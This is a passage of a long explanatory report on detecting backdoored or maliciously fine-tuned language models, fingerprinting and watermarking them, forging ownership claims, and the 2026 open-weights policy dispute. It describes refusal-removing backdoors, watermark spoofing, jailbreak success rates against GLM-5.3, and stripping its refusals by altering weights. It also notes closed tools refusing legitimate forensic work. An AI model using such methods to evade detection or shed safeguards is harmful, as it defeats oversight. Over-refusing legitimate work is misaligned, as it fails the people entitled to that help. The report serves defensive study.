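The researchers tried this on models with backdoors that switched off their refusals. In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of replies to prompts with the trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged only 67% of replies to prompts with the trigger, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in ordinary chats.

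To learn what a model's training had emphasised, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through three public models. A language model then summarised the chats that scored highest and lowest along each direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 2.3% of the summaries mentioned emoji, a much higher share than for the other two models. Qwen also used emoji most often in a follow-up test, in 50% of suitable replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

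However, a topic's absence from the summaries is weak evidence that the training data did not include it. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data but appeared in none of the summaries. The method also can detect only behaviour that occurs in the chats an investigator runs, so it would probably miss phishing unless some of those chats involved it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a way to identify the subject of a model's fine-tuning data using unrelated text. They ran the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their internal activations at each of the first five tokens. One technique translates this average into words. The other scales it up and adds it to the fine-tuned model's activations as the model writes, which produces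 text resembling the training data. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the first technique produced words including "stocks", "investments" and "options". Under the second, the model responded to a request for a joke with advice about high-growth stocks.

The researchers gave these clues to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. They tested it on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and it identified the broad purpose of 91% of them. An agent without the clues managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. Identifying specific details was harder. The agent with the clues scored at least four out of five on 30% of the models, and the agent without them did so on 1%.

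Six of the 33 models had learned to give harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or money. The agent reliably recognised bad training data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six from the activation clues alone. These six models are closer to malicious fine-tuning than the backdoored ones because they gave the bad advice without a trigger. The agent's task was to describe each model's purpose, and all 33 had a narrow one, so the 91% is not an accuracy rate for sorting harmful models from harmless ones.

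The trace seems to arise because the training data is narrow. When every training example concerns the same subject, the model can predict the examples better by always favouring that subject. Minder and colleagues checked this by removing the constant shift, which made the models worse at predicting their own training data. In tests on models trained to believe false facts, the trace mostly disappeared when half of the training texts were unrelated. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A model trained only on phishing emails might therefore be easy to recognise, while one whose maker mixed a few thousand harmful answers into a general chat dataset could be much harder to recognise.

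Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in plain language. The descriptions were accurate in two proof-of-concept settings, one on hidden behaviours and the other on newly learned facts. An investigator would still need to check such a description against the model's behaviour.

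### Comparing the two models' behaviour

An investigator can detect openly removed refusals just by sending the same harmful requests to the base model and the suspect and comparing the answers. Only the requests on which the two models differ help show how refusals have changed. Suppose the base model refuses 34 requests that the suspect answers, and the suspect refuses none that the base model answers. If each difference were equally likely to go in either direction, the chance of this result would be about six in 100 billion. The investigator could be sure that refusals had weakened, but not that anyone had intended it.

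The 55-request test by Lin and colleagues, described earlier, directly measured openly removed refusals, although it compared groups of models rather than each model with its base. The main experiments on weight and activation differences did not cover openly removed refusals. Khilar's and Bulut's backdoors did not involve refusals, and Zhong and Raghunathan's models dropped their refusals only when the trigger was present. The harmful-advice models in the study by Minder and colleagues misbehaved openly, but they were trained to give bad advice, not to stop refusing.

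A refusal test would miss a hidden backdoor unless one of the requests contained the trigger. Comparing the base and fine-tuned models' token probabilities can do better, because a backdoor may slightly affect predictions even without its trigger. Bulut ran both models on six ordinary tasks with the correct answers supplied, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. GPT-6 Astra read this list instead of the weight summary.

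| | From the weights | From the comparison of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers fine-tuned | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Backdoored with LoRA | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean, all layers fine-tuned | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Clean with LoRA | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The comparison takes only twelve runs, one for each combination of model and task, and it worked far better on LoRA. But the tasks must resemble the ones the backdoor affects. An investigator who has no idea what a backdoor might do would need a much wider selection of tasks.

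AI agents can choose the tests themselves. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an agent for companies that let customers fine-tune closed models on company servers. The agent inspects the customer's training data, queries the model before and after fine-tuning, and designs tests to suit the data. It detected about 50% of harmful fine-tuning jobs at a false-positive rate of 1%, including some whose training data were in a secret code. Someone who has only downloaded a model would probably do worse, because the training data are usually unavailable.

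Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as questions about hazardous biology, check whether fine-tuning has made the model more able to cause harm as well as more willing. Developers sometimes run them on their own worst-case fine-tunes before a release. If a suspect model scores higher than its base model, it may only be refusing fewer questions, because a model that refuses half the questions will score badly whatever it knows.

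Some base models also hold knowledge that their developers have tried to suppress. Zhong and Raghunathan took a model that had been trained to forget hazardous biology and restored 77% of its original performance on a test of that subject by adjusting its activations. A suspect model that outscores such a base may have recovered old knowledge without learning anything new. A fairer comparison would use a version of the base model that answers every question and has had no knowledge suppressed. Even then, a model fine-tuned on virology papers for a vaccine laboratory could show the same gain as one fine-tuned for an attack.

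## Deciding what a positive result proves

A detector can raise a false alarm or find a mark that someone forged. Even a genuine mark identifies only a model, so an investigator needs other evidence to identify the person who used it.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a mail service handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are phishing emails from a model with a trigger-tag. The detector catches 97% of these emails and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages, which are the rates Aremu and colleagues measured for one of the better statistical tags. It correctly flags 970 messages and wrongly flags 9,990, so only about 9% of its flags are right.

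Other messages outnumber the phishing emails by 999 to 1, so the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half the flags to be right.

Small tests cannot establish a rate that low. As noted earlier, a tag with no false alarms on 100 emails could still have a true rate of up to 3.7%. In general, when a detector makes no errors in *n* trials, the upper end of the 95% interval is

$$\frac{3.84}{n+3.84}$$

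At a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, the mail service would wrongly flag about 37,000 messages, and fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct. To be reasonably sure that at least half were correct, the service would have to test about 4,000 harmless messages without any false alarms. Those messages would also have to resemble its real mail, most of which comes from people and other software. Aremu and colleagues tested harmless emails that the tagged model had written.

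### Combining evidence

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a flag on an investigator's suspicion:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{tagged phishing})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{anything else})}$$

With the rates above, the fraction is 0.97/0.01, or 97, which turns odds of 1 to 999 into about 1 to 10. If the investigator already had good reason to put the chance at one in ten, the same flag would raise it to about 92%.

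Several flagged outputs from one source are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose that one account in 1,000 sends phishing emails from the tagged model. If the investigator checks two messages from an account and the detector flags both, the fraction becomes 97², or about 9,400, and the probability that the account uses the tagged model rises to 90%. If the detector also flags a third message, the probability rises to 99.9%.

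This calculation is valid only if the investigator also counts the messages that the detector did not flag. An account that sends 200 harmless messages will trigger two false alarms on average. The errors must also be independent, and they are not if the messages share a template. Someone who can query a suspect service can largely avoid both problems by choosing a varied set of prompts in advance and counting every reply.

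Different kinds of evidence can be more persuasive than repeated runs of one test. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) describes such evidence against Llama3-V, a model from a Stanford project. Its code closely resembled that of a model from the Chinese company ModelBest, with some variables renamed, and its tokenizer included special symbols that ModelBest had defined. It could also read ancient Chinese characters that ModelBest had scanned and labelled by hand but never published, and it made the same mistakes as ModelBest's model. Two good models might independently read a character correctly, but they are unlikely to make many of the same errors.

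The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro model rested on much narrower evidence. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which compared how the spread of the attention weights varies from layer to layer. Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B had a correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models tested fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei's laboratory said it had developed and trained the model independently, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Twelve models make only 66 pairs, too few to show how rarely unrelated models reach 0.927.

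That dispute helped prompt *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a more cautious tool designed on the view that a false accusation is the worst error an ancestry test can make. It combines four kinds of measurement from a model's weights and shows each score beside the scores of unrelated models. If it cannot compute a measurement, it substitutes the average for unrelated pairs, so missing data does not count as a match. It reports a match only at a probability of 0.90 or more and calls anything from 0.50 to 0.90 inconclusive. For a match, it says only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" the other model.

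The tool produced no false positives on 107 unrelated pairs, which the researchers interpret as "no errors at this scale". By the formula above, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.5%. The four measurements also come from the same weights, so they are not independent evidence in the way that Llama3-V's code and its reading mistakes were.

### Matching the wrong model

A test can also find a real resemblance and still identify the wrong model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a way to identify the model behind a service by repeatedly asking it for a single token and recording how often each answer appears. At one threshold, the method rejects 7.3% of true matches and accepts 7.3% of false ones. An investigator who used that threshold to compare a service with 164 models that the service does not use would expect about 12 false matches.

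Heavy training can make a model resemble a different family from the one it was built from. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but by this method it looked more like Qwen models than like any Llama model.

Merged models raise a further difficulty, because the result depends on which candidates the investigator considers. Bin Adil and Aamir estimate each parent's share by treating the merged model's weights *y* as a mixture of the candidates' weights *x*ᵢ:

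$$y\approx\sum_i\alpha_i x_i,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

The method estimates each candidate parent's share, *α*ᵢ, by finding the values that best fit a sample of the weights. For a merge with published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, it recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. But when a model's true parent was missing from the list of candidates, the method assigned 44% to a grandparent. The program did not classify that model as a merge, but an investigator who looked only at the shares could have blamed the grandparent's developer.

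An ancestry match also doesn't show that anyone fine-tuned the model. The same program has trouble distinguishing light fine-tuning from 4-bit quantization, and it misclassified one lightly fine-tuned version of Llama 2 as a quantized copy. Since removing refusals takes little training, it could misclassify some uncensored models the same way.

### Forged ownership claims

Most fingerprinting research assumes that the accuser is honest. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied dishonest accusers in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*. In the procedure they examined, an accuser shows a judge that a suspect's image classifier gives planted answers to secret inputs. A dishonest accuser can instead choose inputs on which many independently trained models make the same mistake. Such false claims succeeded against all five schemes they tested and against Amazon's commercial image-recognition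 service.

Even a genuine timestamp does not solve the problem, because the accuser can register the inputs before the suspect's model exists, as *FIT-Print* (2025) also points out. The timestamp proves that the accuser had the inputs early, but not that unrelated models would fail the test. A judge therefore has to try the inputs on independent models too.

The judge also has to set the pass mark before seeing any claim. A mark just above the scores of independent models makes false claims easy, while a mark at the lowest score of known copies lets a thief escape detection by making small changes to the model. Liu and colleagues think a value between these is the most sensible in practice.

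Language models have a similar weakness. *SELF* (2025) made the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look very similar to Llama 2 7B under an existing fingerprint, HuRef, by choosing the input tokens, without altering either model. The judge, not the accuser, should therefore choose the inputs for any test that depends on them.

Chain & Hash, one of the planted fingerprints described earlier, limits the accuser's freedom in another way. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, take a list *R* of 256 possible answers and use a cryptographic hash to pick one for each question *q*ᵢ in a set *Q*:

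$$j=\operatorname{Hash}(q_i\,\|\,Q\,\|\,R)\bmod 256$$

The planted answer is number *j* on the list. The hash covers the whole set of questions, so changing one question changes the answers to all of them, and nobody can choose the answers to suit a model they have already seen.

Russinovich and colleagues accept a claim if at least two of ten answers match. If an unmarked model gives each planted answer one time in 1,000, it will pass about 4.5 times in 100,000. That figure holds only if the accuser tried just one set of questions. Someone who tried 22,000 sets could expect one to pass by luck, so a judge should require the accuser to register the set in advance or raise the pass mark. With a pass mark of five, an unmarked model would pass by chance less than once in a trillion attempts.

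Several developers may have valid claims to the same model if each added a fingerprint in turn. Russinovich and colleagues would determine who came first by testing the earliest public version. If the version the second developer started from already contains another developer's fingerprint, that other developer came first.

### Imitated marks and blameless developers

A text watermark can lead to a false accusation even when the detector works correctly. Someone can edit watermarked text into something harmful while leaving enough of the original wording for the watermark to survive. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a watermarked tribute edited into a harsh attack. The watermark correctly showed where much of the wording came from, but the model had not written the attack.

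Others imitate a watermark by learning it from a large sample of a model's output. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) developed a test for such imitations. An imitator mainly learns which tokens are green after word sequences that are common in the sample, so green tokens in forged text tend to cluster in common phrases. Genuine watermarking software favours green tokens equally after rare and common sequences. The test compares the clustering in a suspect text with the clustering in text that the real model writes from the same opening words.

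At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected between 16% and 62% of forgeries with 500 tokens, and between 91% and 100% with 3,000. An investigator would therefore usually need several texts from the same source. The test cannot detect forgeries if the key has leaked, because a forger with the key can generate text just as the real software does.

This forgery test may not suit open-weight models either. One of the two kinds of forgery in the experiments came from a model trained on watermarked text, and some developers watermark open weights the same way. Their models would probably leave the same clusters, so the test could mistake genuine output for a forgery.

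A person who wants to discredit the developer of an open-weight model has little need to forge its watermark. As Gloaguen and colleagues note in their study of open models, anyone can get the released model to write harmful text, and the watermark in that text will be genuine. The watermark then correctly identifies the base model, but its developer may have had nothing to do with the harm. A positive result therefore shows that the text probably came from that model or a descendant of it, but not who ran the model.

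### Who should hold the key

If only the developer has the key, everyone else has to take the developer's word for the result, even when the developer has a stake in it. Sharing the key widely brings the risks of leaks and forgery described earlier.

A developer could let outsiders submit texts to a detector without giving them the key, but users would still learn from each answer whether a text carries the mark. According to *RLSpoofer* (2026), some forgers query a detector repeatedly while writing, until a text passes. Aremu and colleagues warn that people can probe an available detector in the same way to find harmful text it misses. A public detector that gives numerical scores would help both groups more than one that answers only yes or no.

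Using planted prompts risks exposing them, as described earlier. *iSeal* (2025) considers a suspect who controls the whole service and can record the prompts, share them with others or alter the replies. A developer should therefore plant many more prompts than one test needs and never reuse a prompt after sending it to a hostile service.

A neutral laboratory could hold the key, limit the number of checks and keep a record of each one. The developer could publish a hash of the key when releasing the model, to prove later that nobody had invented the key to fit the evidence. Before reporting a match, the laboratory could run the same test on unrelated models and with wrong keys.

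Ancestry tests that compare weights avoid much of this because they need no secret, so anyone with both models can repeat the calculation. Bin Adil and Aamir say no neutral party could rerun HonestAGI's analysis in the Pangu dispute because it had disappeared from the web. If a host removes a model because of an ancestry test, voluntarily or because the law requires it, the model's maker should be able to repeat the test.

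### A separate copy for each recipient

All the marks discussed so far are the same in every copy of a model. Film studios, however, have long put a different mark in each copy of a film they distribute, so that they can trace a leaked version to whoever received it (Fernandez, 2025, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*).

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, do the same for language models. Their method relies on the fact, explained earlier, that reordering hidden units leaves a model's output unchanged:

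1. For each of the two main parts of every layer, the developer chooses 256 possible orderings at random. One byte is enough to specify one of them.
2. Each recipient gets a different code. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers, so the code is 64 bytes long.
3. The developer reorders the units according to the code and sends out that copy.
4. If a copy leaks, the developer applies all 256 orderings to each part of the original model, finds the one closest to the leaked weights and reads off the code.

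A leaked copy does not have to match perfectly. The chance that an unrelated code would agree with a given recipient's in at least eight of the 64 bytes is about *P* = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. With *N* recipients, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-P)^N$$

or about 2 in 100 million for 100 recipients.

In tests by Fernandez and colleagues, the developer could still read every byte after half the weights were pruned, and after fine-tuning, though they fine-tuned only one model. After quantization to 3 bits, a quick reading recovered 72% of the bytes and a full reading recovered all. Marking a copy took less than four seconds and, because of rounding, changed about 0.2% of the tokens the model chose.

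The method needs the leaked weights. Since the mark does not affect the output, it cannot trace a phishing email or identify the model behind a chat service. A recipient who knows the method can also erase the code by rearranging the weights, which does not harm the model. The developer can then show only that the copy is unauthorised. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later design that uses a product of weight matrices and is meant to survive such rearrangement.

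Even an intact code identifies who received a copy, not who misused it. Miqu, the leaked model mentioned earlier, appeared online in January 2024. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked a "watermarked" version of an old Mistral model. A mark of this kind could have led Mistral to the customer, but finding the employee would have required other evidence, such as access logs. Everyone who later downloaded Miqu would have had a copy with the same mark.

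Giving each recipient a differently watermarked copy suits gated release, where a developer gives the weights to a limited number of known recipients under a contract. In a public release, people can download a model under false names or get it from someone else. Each copy would also have a different hash, so users could no longer check their files against a single published value.

Marked copies raise a privacy objection because the developer has to know who every recipient is and keep a list. Because the mark can survive fine-tuning, it could identify someone who publishes an altered model under a pseudonym, including a security researcher who has done nothing wrong. Putting a user's identity into a model's output would add the tracking risk described earlier. Gloaguen and colleagues also warn that a forger could imitate a particular user's mark, which could incriminate an innocent person.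 A developer could reduce the risk from marked copies by keeping only the codes and leaving the names with a separate organisation, which would reveal a name only for a specific investigation.

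## The dispute over restricting open weights

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether to restrict the release or use of capable open-weight models. Proposals range from banning certain models to testing every powerful model before release, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a middle path. Reliable tracing would give developers and investigators some information about what people do with a model after its release. That would matter to several of the arguments, but it would probably change fewer positions than one might expect.

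### The case for restriction

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement the company published in July 2026 that nobody can withdraw a model's weights after their release, and that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open models or monitor their use.

Users can also train away a model's refusals. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but CAISI warned that people who run a model themselves can still bypass its safeguards. Tamper-resistant training has not solved this problem. *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a summary of an article in that magazine, mentions a recent preprint which found that no current approach withstands every attack.

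The third difficulty is monitoring. According to the same summary, Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, but downloaded models have no such filters.

How much this matters depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. Amodei worries that in biology they cannot, because a capable model might help someone prepare an attack quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He treats this as a question to test before release, not as an established fact.

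Reliable tracing would help most with monitoring. If a text watermark survived malicious fine-tuning, a developer could detect that its model was being used in a new wave of fraud and estimate how large it was. The developer still could not withdraw the model or restore its refusals. In Amodei's biological example, a trace would appear only after an attack, if at all. Tracing would also deter few people, since it would not identify them.

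### The case against restriction

#### Privacy and access for dissidents

People who run a model on their own computers don't have to share what they do with a company. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) gives the example of a dissident who uses AI to plan a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her plans go to a company that may have to hand over user data when a government asks. Closed models also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which many people under authoritarian governments do not have. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists to use AI.

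This argument applies mainly to small models. Gladstein acknowledges that the models people can run on a phone are too weak for the personal assistants that activists need. The most capable open models need far more memory than a laptop has. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, has 753 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so its weights take up about 377 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Restricting only the most powerful models would not affect the models the dissident can already run, but it might slow the improvement of small models, because developers often train them on the output of large ones.

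Better tracing could be a disadvantage for this group. A government with the key to a text watermark could identify leaflets written with a particular model, and separately marked copies would carry the privacy risk described earlier.

#### Cost, competition and control

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, is the most prominent statement of the economic case for open weights. Its signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training one from scratch or paying the highest prices for routine tasks. They add that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single provider. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, also considers open models important for analysing sensitive data, for regulated work and for authorised security testing.

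Running open weights takes skill, however. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, gives them eight out of ten for operational control but points out that an organisation without that skill may have to pay another company to run them, which makes it dependent again. Tracing has little effect on any of this, provided that the mark does not noticeably reduce the quality of the model's output.

#### Research and security

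Outside researchers can examine an open model's weights, retrain it and test it in ways that the provider of a closed model would not allow. Most of the experiments in the previous sections, including those that showed how easily fine-tuning erases a watermark, used open models such as Llama 2.

The letter's signatories compare open models to open-source software, whose users find and fix its flaws. The comparison is only partly apt. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes that community review generally makes open software more secure, but open weights also let users remove a model's guardrails with little effort. Publishing a corrected version also helps less with models than with software, because someone misusing a model has no reason to install a safer one.

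An open model helped defenders in at least one clear case. In July 2026, investigators examined a breach at Hugging Face, which the MIT Technology Review article attributed to OpenAI agents. Closed American tools refused to analyse the attacker's code, according to the news site The Next Web, so the investigators used the open model GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 actions. The case shows that refusals can obstruct legitimate security work. It is weaker evidence that weights must be public, because a closed provider could also give approved investigators a version with fewer refusals.

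#### Power and national independence

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly argues that an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open. It also concedes that open weights remove any gatekeeper who could keep criminals out.

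Governments have a similar concern. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty of these involve language models, and 40 of the 50 disclose how they build them. Of those 40, 17 start from scratch, 19 start from an existing open model, and four do both, so 23 depend at least partly on someone else's release. But the leading open models are now Chinese, and the Centre for Future Generations warns that Europe would be replacing one dependency with another if it adopted them uncritically.

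A government that pays for a "national" model could use an ancestry test to check whether the model descends from a foreign one, but the contractor would have to hand over the weights for testing.

#### The burden of proof

Some opponents of restriction accept that it might be justified one day. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* proposes allowing powerful open models by default and restricting them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Under this rule, tracing an attack to a model would count against restriction only if doing so reduced harm.

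### Marginal risk

Many of these disagreements turn on marginal risk, which is the harm that open release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and existing tools:

$$\text{marginal risk}=\text{expected harm with the release}-\text{expected harm without it}$$

Studies of a model's risks can easily overlook what people could do without it. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, cites an MIT study of the information that language models could provide about building bioweapons. The study did not compare this with what people could find on the internet. Later studies by RAND and OpenAI made that comparison, and neither found that participants with a language model did significantly better than those with only the internet. These later studies tested much weaker models than today's, so their method is more useful than their results for assessing the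 current risk.

In a 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the risks. In the chapter on geopolitics, it warned that countries of concern could learn from open models and so weaken the effect of American export controls on chips. It noted that leading labs had already used Llama 2's design to build models with similar capabilities. The main fear in 2024 was that rivals would benefit from American open models, but by 2026 the government was also worried about American companies using Chinese ones.

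#### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied the idea before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, in a malicious fine-tuning experiment by Wallace and colleagues. They trained the model in biology using reinforcement learning on relevant tasks with web browsing, and in hacking using capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player breaks into a practice system. They then compared the trained model with o3, which was stronger, and with existing open models. The trained model may have been slightly more capable in biology than the open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

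This is a much better test than asking the released model harmful questions, because it accounts for how someone might change the weights. However, it covers only the training methods that OpenAI's researchers tried, and others may find better ones. The comparison with existing open models also has a weakness. If each new release is only slightly more capable than the last, every developer can say its own model adds little risk, even though the total increase over several years is large.

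#### How far open models trail

How far open models trail closed ones affects how much time defenders have to prepare. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a closed Anthropic model from February, four months earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that open models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The two estimates come from different tests, so they do not necessarily conflict.

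Both sides can use a short gap between open and closed models as evidence. Opponents of restrictions can argue that an open release adds less if closed models already have the same abilities. Supporters can respond that closed models usually come with safeguards and account checks, so an open release makes the same abilities available without them. AISI adds that the gap gives defenders with access to the best closed systems a chance to act before others get similar abilities without the same safeguards.

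Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* is sceptical of such warnings. It points out that people also described open models as extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and that the concern passed both times. Past false alarms are a good reason to ask for evidence, but we can infer little from them about models that can do things GPT-2 could not.

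#### Evidence from attacks

In November 2026, according to CyberScoop, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. This is more direct evidence of actual misuse of open models than the 2024 study of criminal services, in which nearly all the applications with a known model used a closed one. It does not establish the marginal risk, because some of the attackers might have bought resold access if no open model had been available.

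Reliable tracing could help fill this gap. By identifying the models used in attacks, investigators could estimate how many attacks used open models and how many used closed ones. The count for open models would probably be too low, because many attacks would carry no mark. Investigators would also still have to estimate what the attackers would have done without open models. Even so, a rough count would improve on the present evidence and could change the minds of people who want proof of harm before accepting restrictions.

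### The threat of a ban in July 2026

The public dispute grew out of the success of Chinese models. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June, a day after Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 went offline. Z.ai cited the ban on Fable 5 as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. In mid-July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones.

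Reports of possible American action followed within days. The year before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would effectively have barred American companies from using their models without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open-weight models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it had trained Kimi K3 on the output of one of Anthropic's models.

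On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were both critical of open weights. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors.

#### The industry letter

The industry letter appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with organising it, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says that Microsoft shepherded it. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including OpenAI, even though OpenAI had shared Anthropic's position shortly before.

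The signatories acknowledged that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argued that the right response was to give defenders models as capable as the attackers', because open models let many teams find and repair weaknesses. They also warned that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. Tracing would remove only the first of the two difficulties they acknowledged, since a traced model is no easier to reverse.

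#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout. In the statement of 27 July, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models, which it could do in secret without releasing any weights.

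He instead proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Mishcon de Reya considered Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but objected that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers. Mandatory tests could also have much the same effect as a ban, depending on their design. If a test requires models to keep refusing harmful requests after any kind of fine-tuning, no current open model with dangerous abilities would pass. If it instead measures what a model can do after malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI's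 did, a less capable open model could still pass.

#### What tracing could settle

Tracing could affect the dispute over distillation most. Both Amodei and the signatories favour targeted legal measures against improper distillation, although the signatories stress that the technique is common and legitimate. A closed-model company that had watermarked its output could use the method of Sander and colleagues to look for traces of the watermark in a suspect model, but a positive result would not show whether the model's developer had obtained the text lawfully.

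Tracing could even make a ban easier to enforce. Someone could try to evade the ban by fine-tuning Kimi K3, giving it an American name and selling access to it. The ancestry tests described earlier can recognise most such models from their weights, but inspectors would need legal authority to examine weights that a company keeps private.

### Commercial interests

Companies on both sides stand to gain from the policies they support. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and restrictions on open models would weaken some of its cheapest competitors. It was approaching a stock-market listing that might value it at a trillion dollars, according to Axios. Nvidia sells the chips used to run open models, so it benefits when more organisations run their own. Microsoft and Dell, two other signatories, sell cloud services and servers. Z.ai's shares rose by 33% when it launched GLM-5.2.

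These interests are a reason to check each company's claims, but they do not make the claims false. They also strengthen the case for neutral testing, since a closed-model company that checks a competitor for distillation benefits from a positive result, while a company that profits from open models benefits from a negative one.

### The GLM-5.3 report

In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 but would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On 29 September, Anthropic researchers published tests of the released model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had made available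 only to selected organisations five months earlier.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full control of a program, 100 tasks from open-source projects | 4% | 6% |

Vonk (2026) summarises these results in *Open weights, no brakes*. The two models are statistically indistinguishable on both tests. If they were equally good at the first test and the attempts were independent, a gap at least this large would arise about half the time.

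GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero on the second test, and Anthropic took this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. GLM-5.3's four successes are fairly weak evidence for that on their own. If GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were equally capable, all four successes would come from GLM-5.3 by chance about one time in 16. Longer sessions with researchers supported the claim, because GLM-5.3 found several unknown bugs in a popular browser and combined them into a working attack.

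Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique, while the attacks they tried on safeguarded Claude models failed. They also altered GLM-5.3's weights to remove most of its refusals, for about $4,400 in computing costs. The altered model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Other people had posted modified versions online within days of the model's release.

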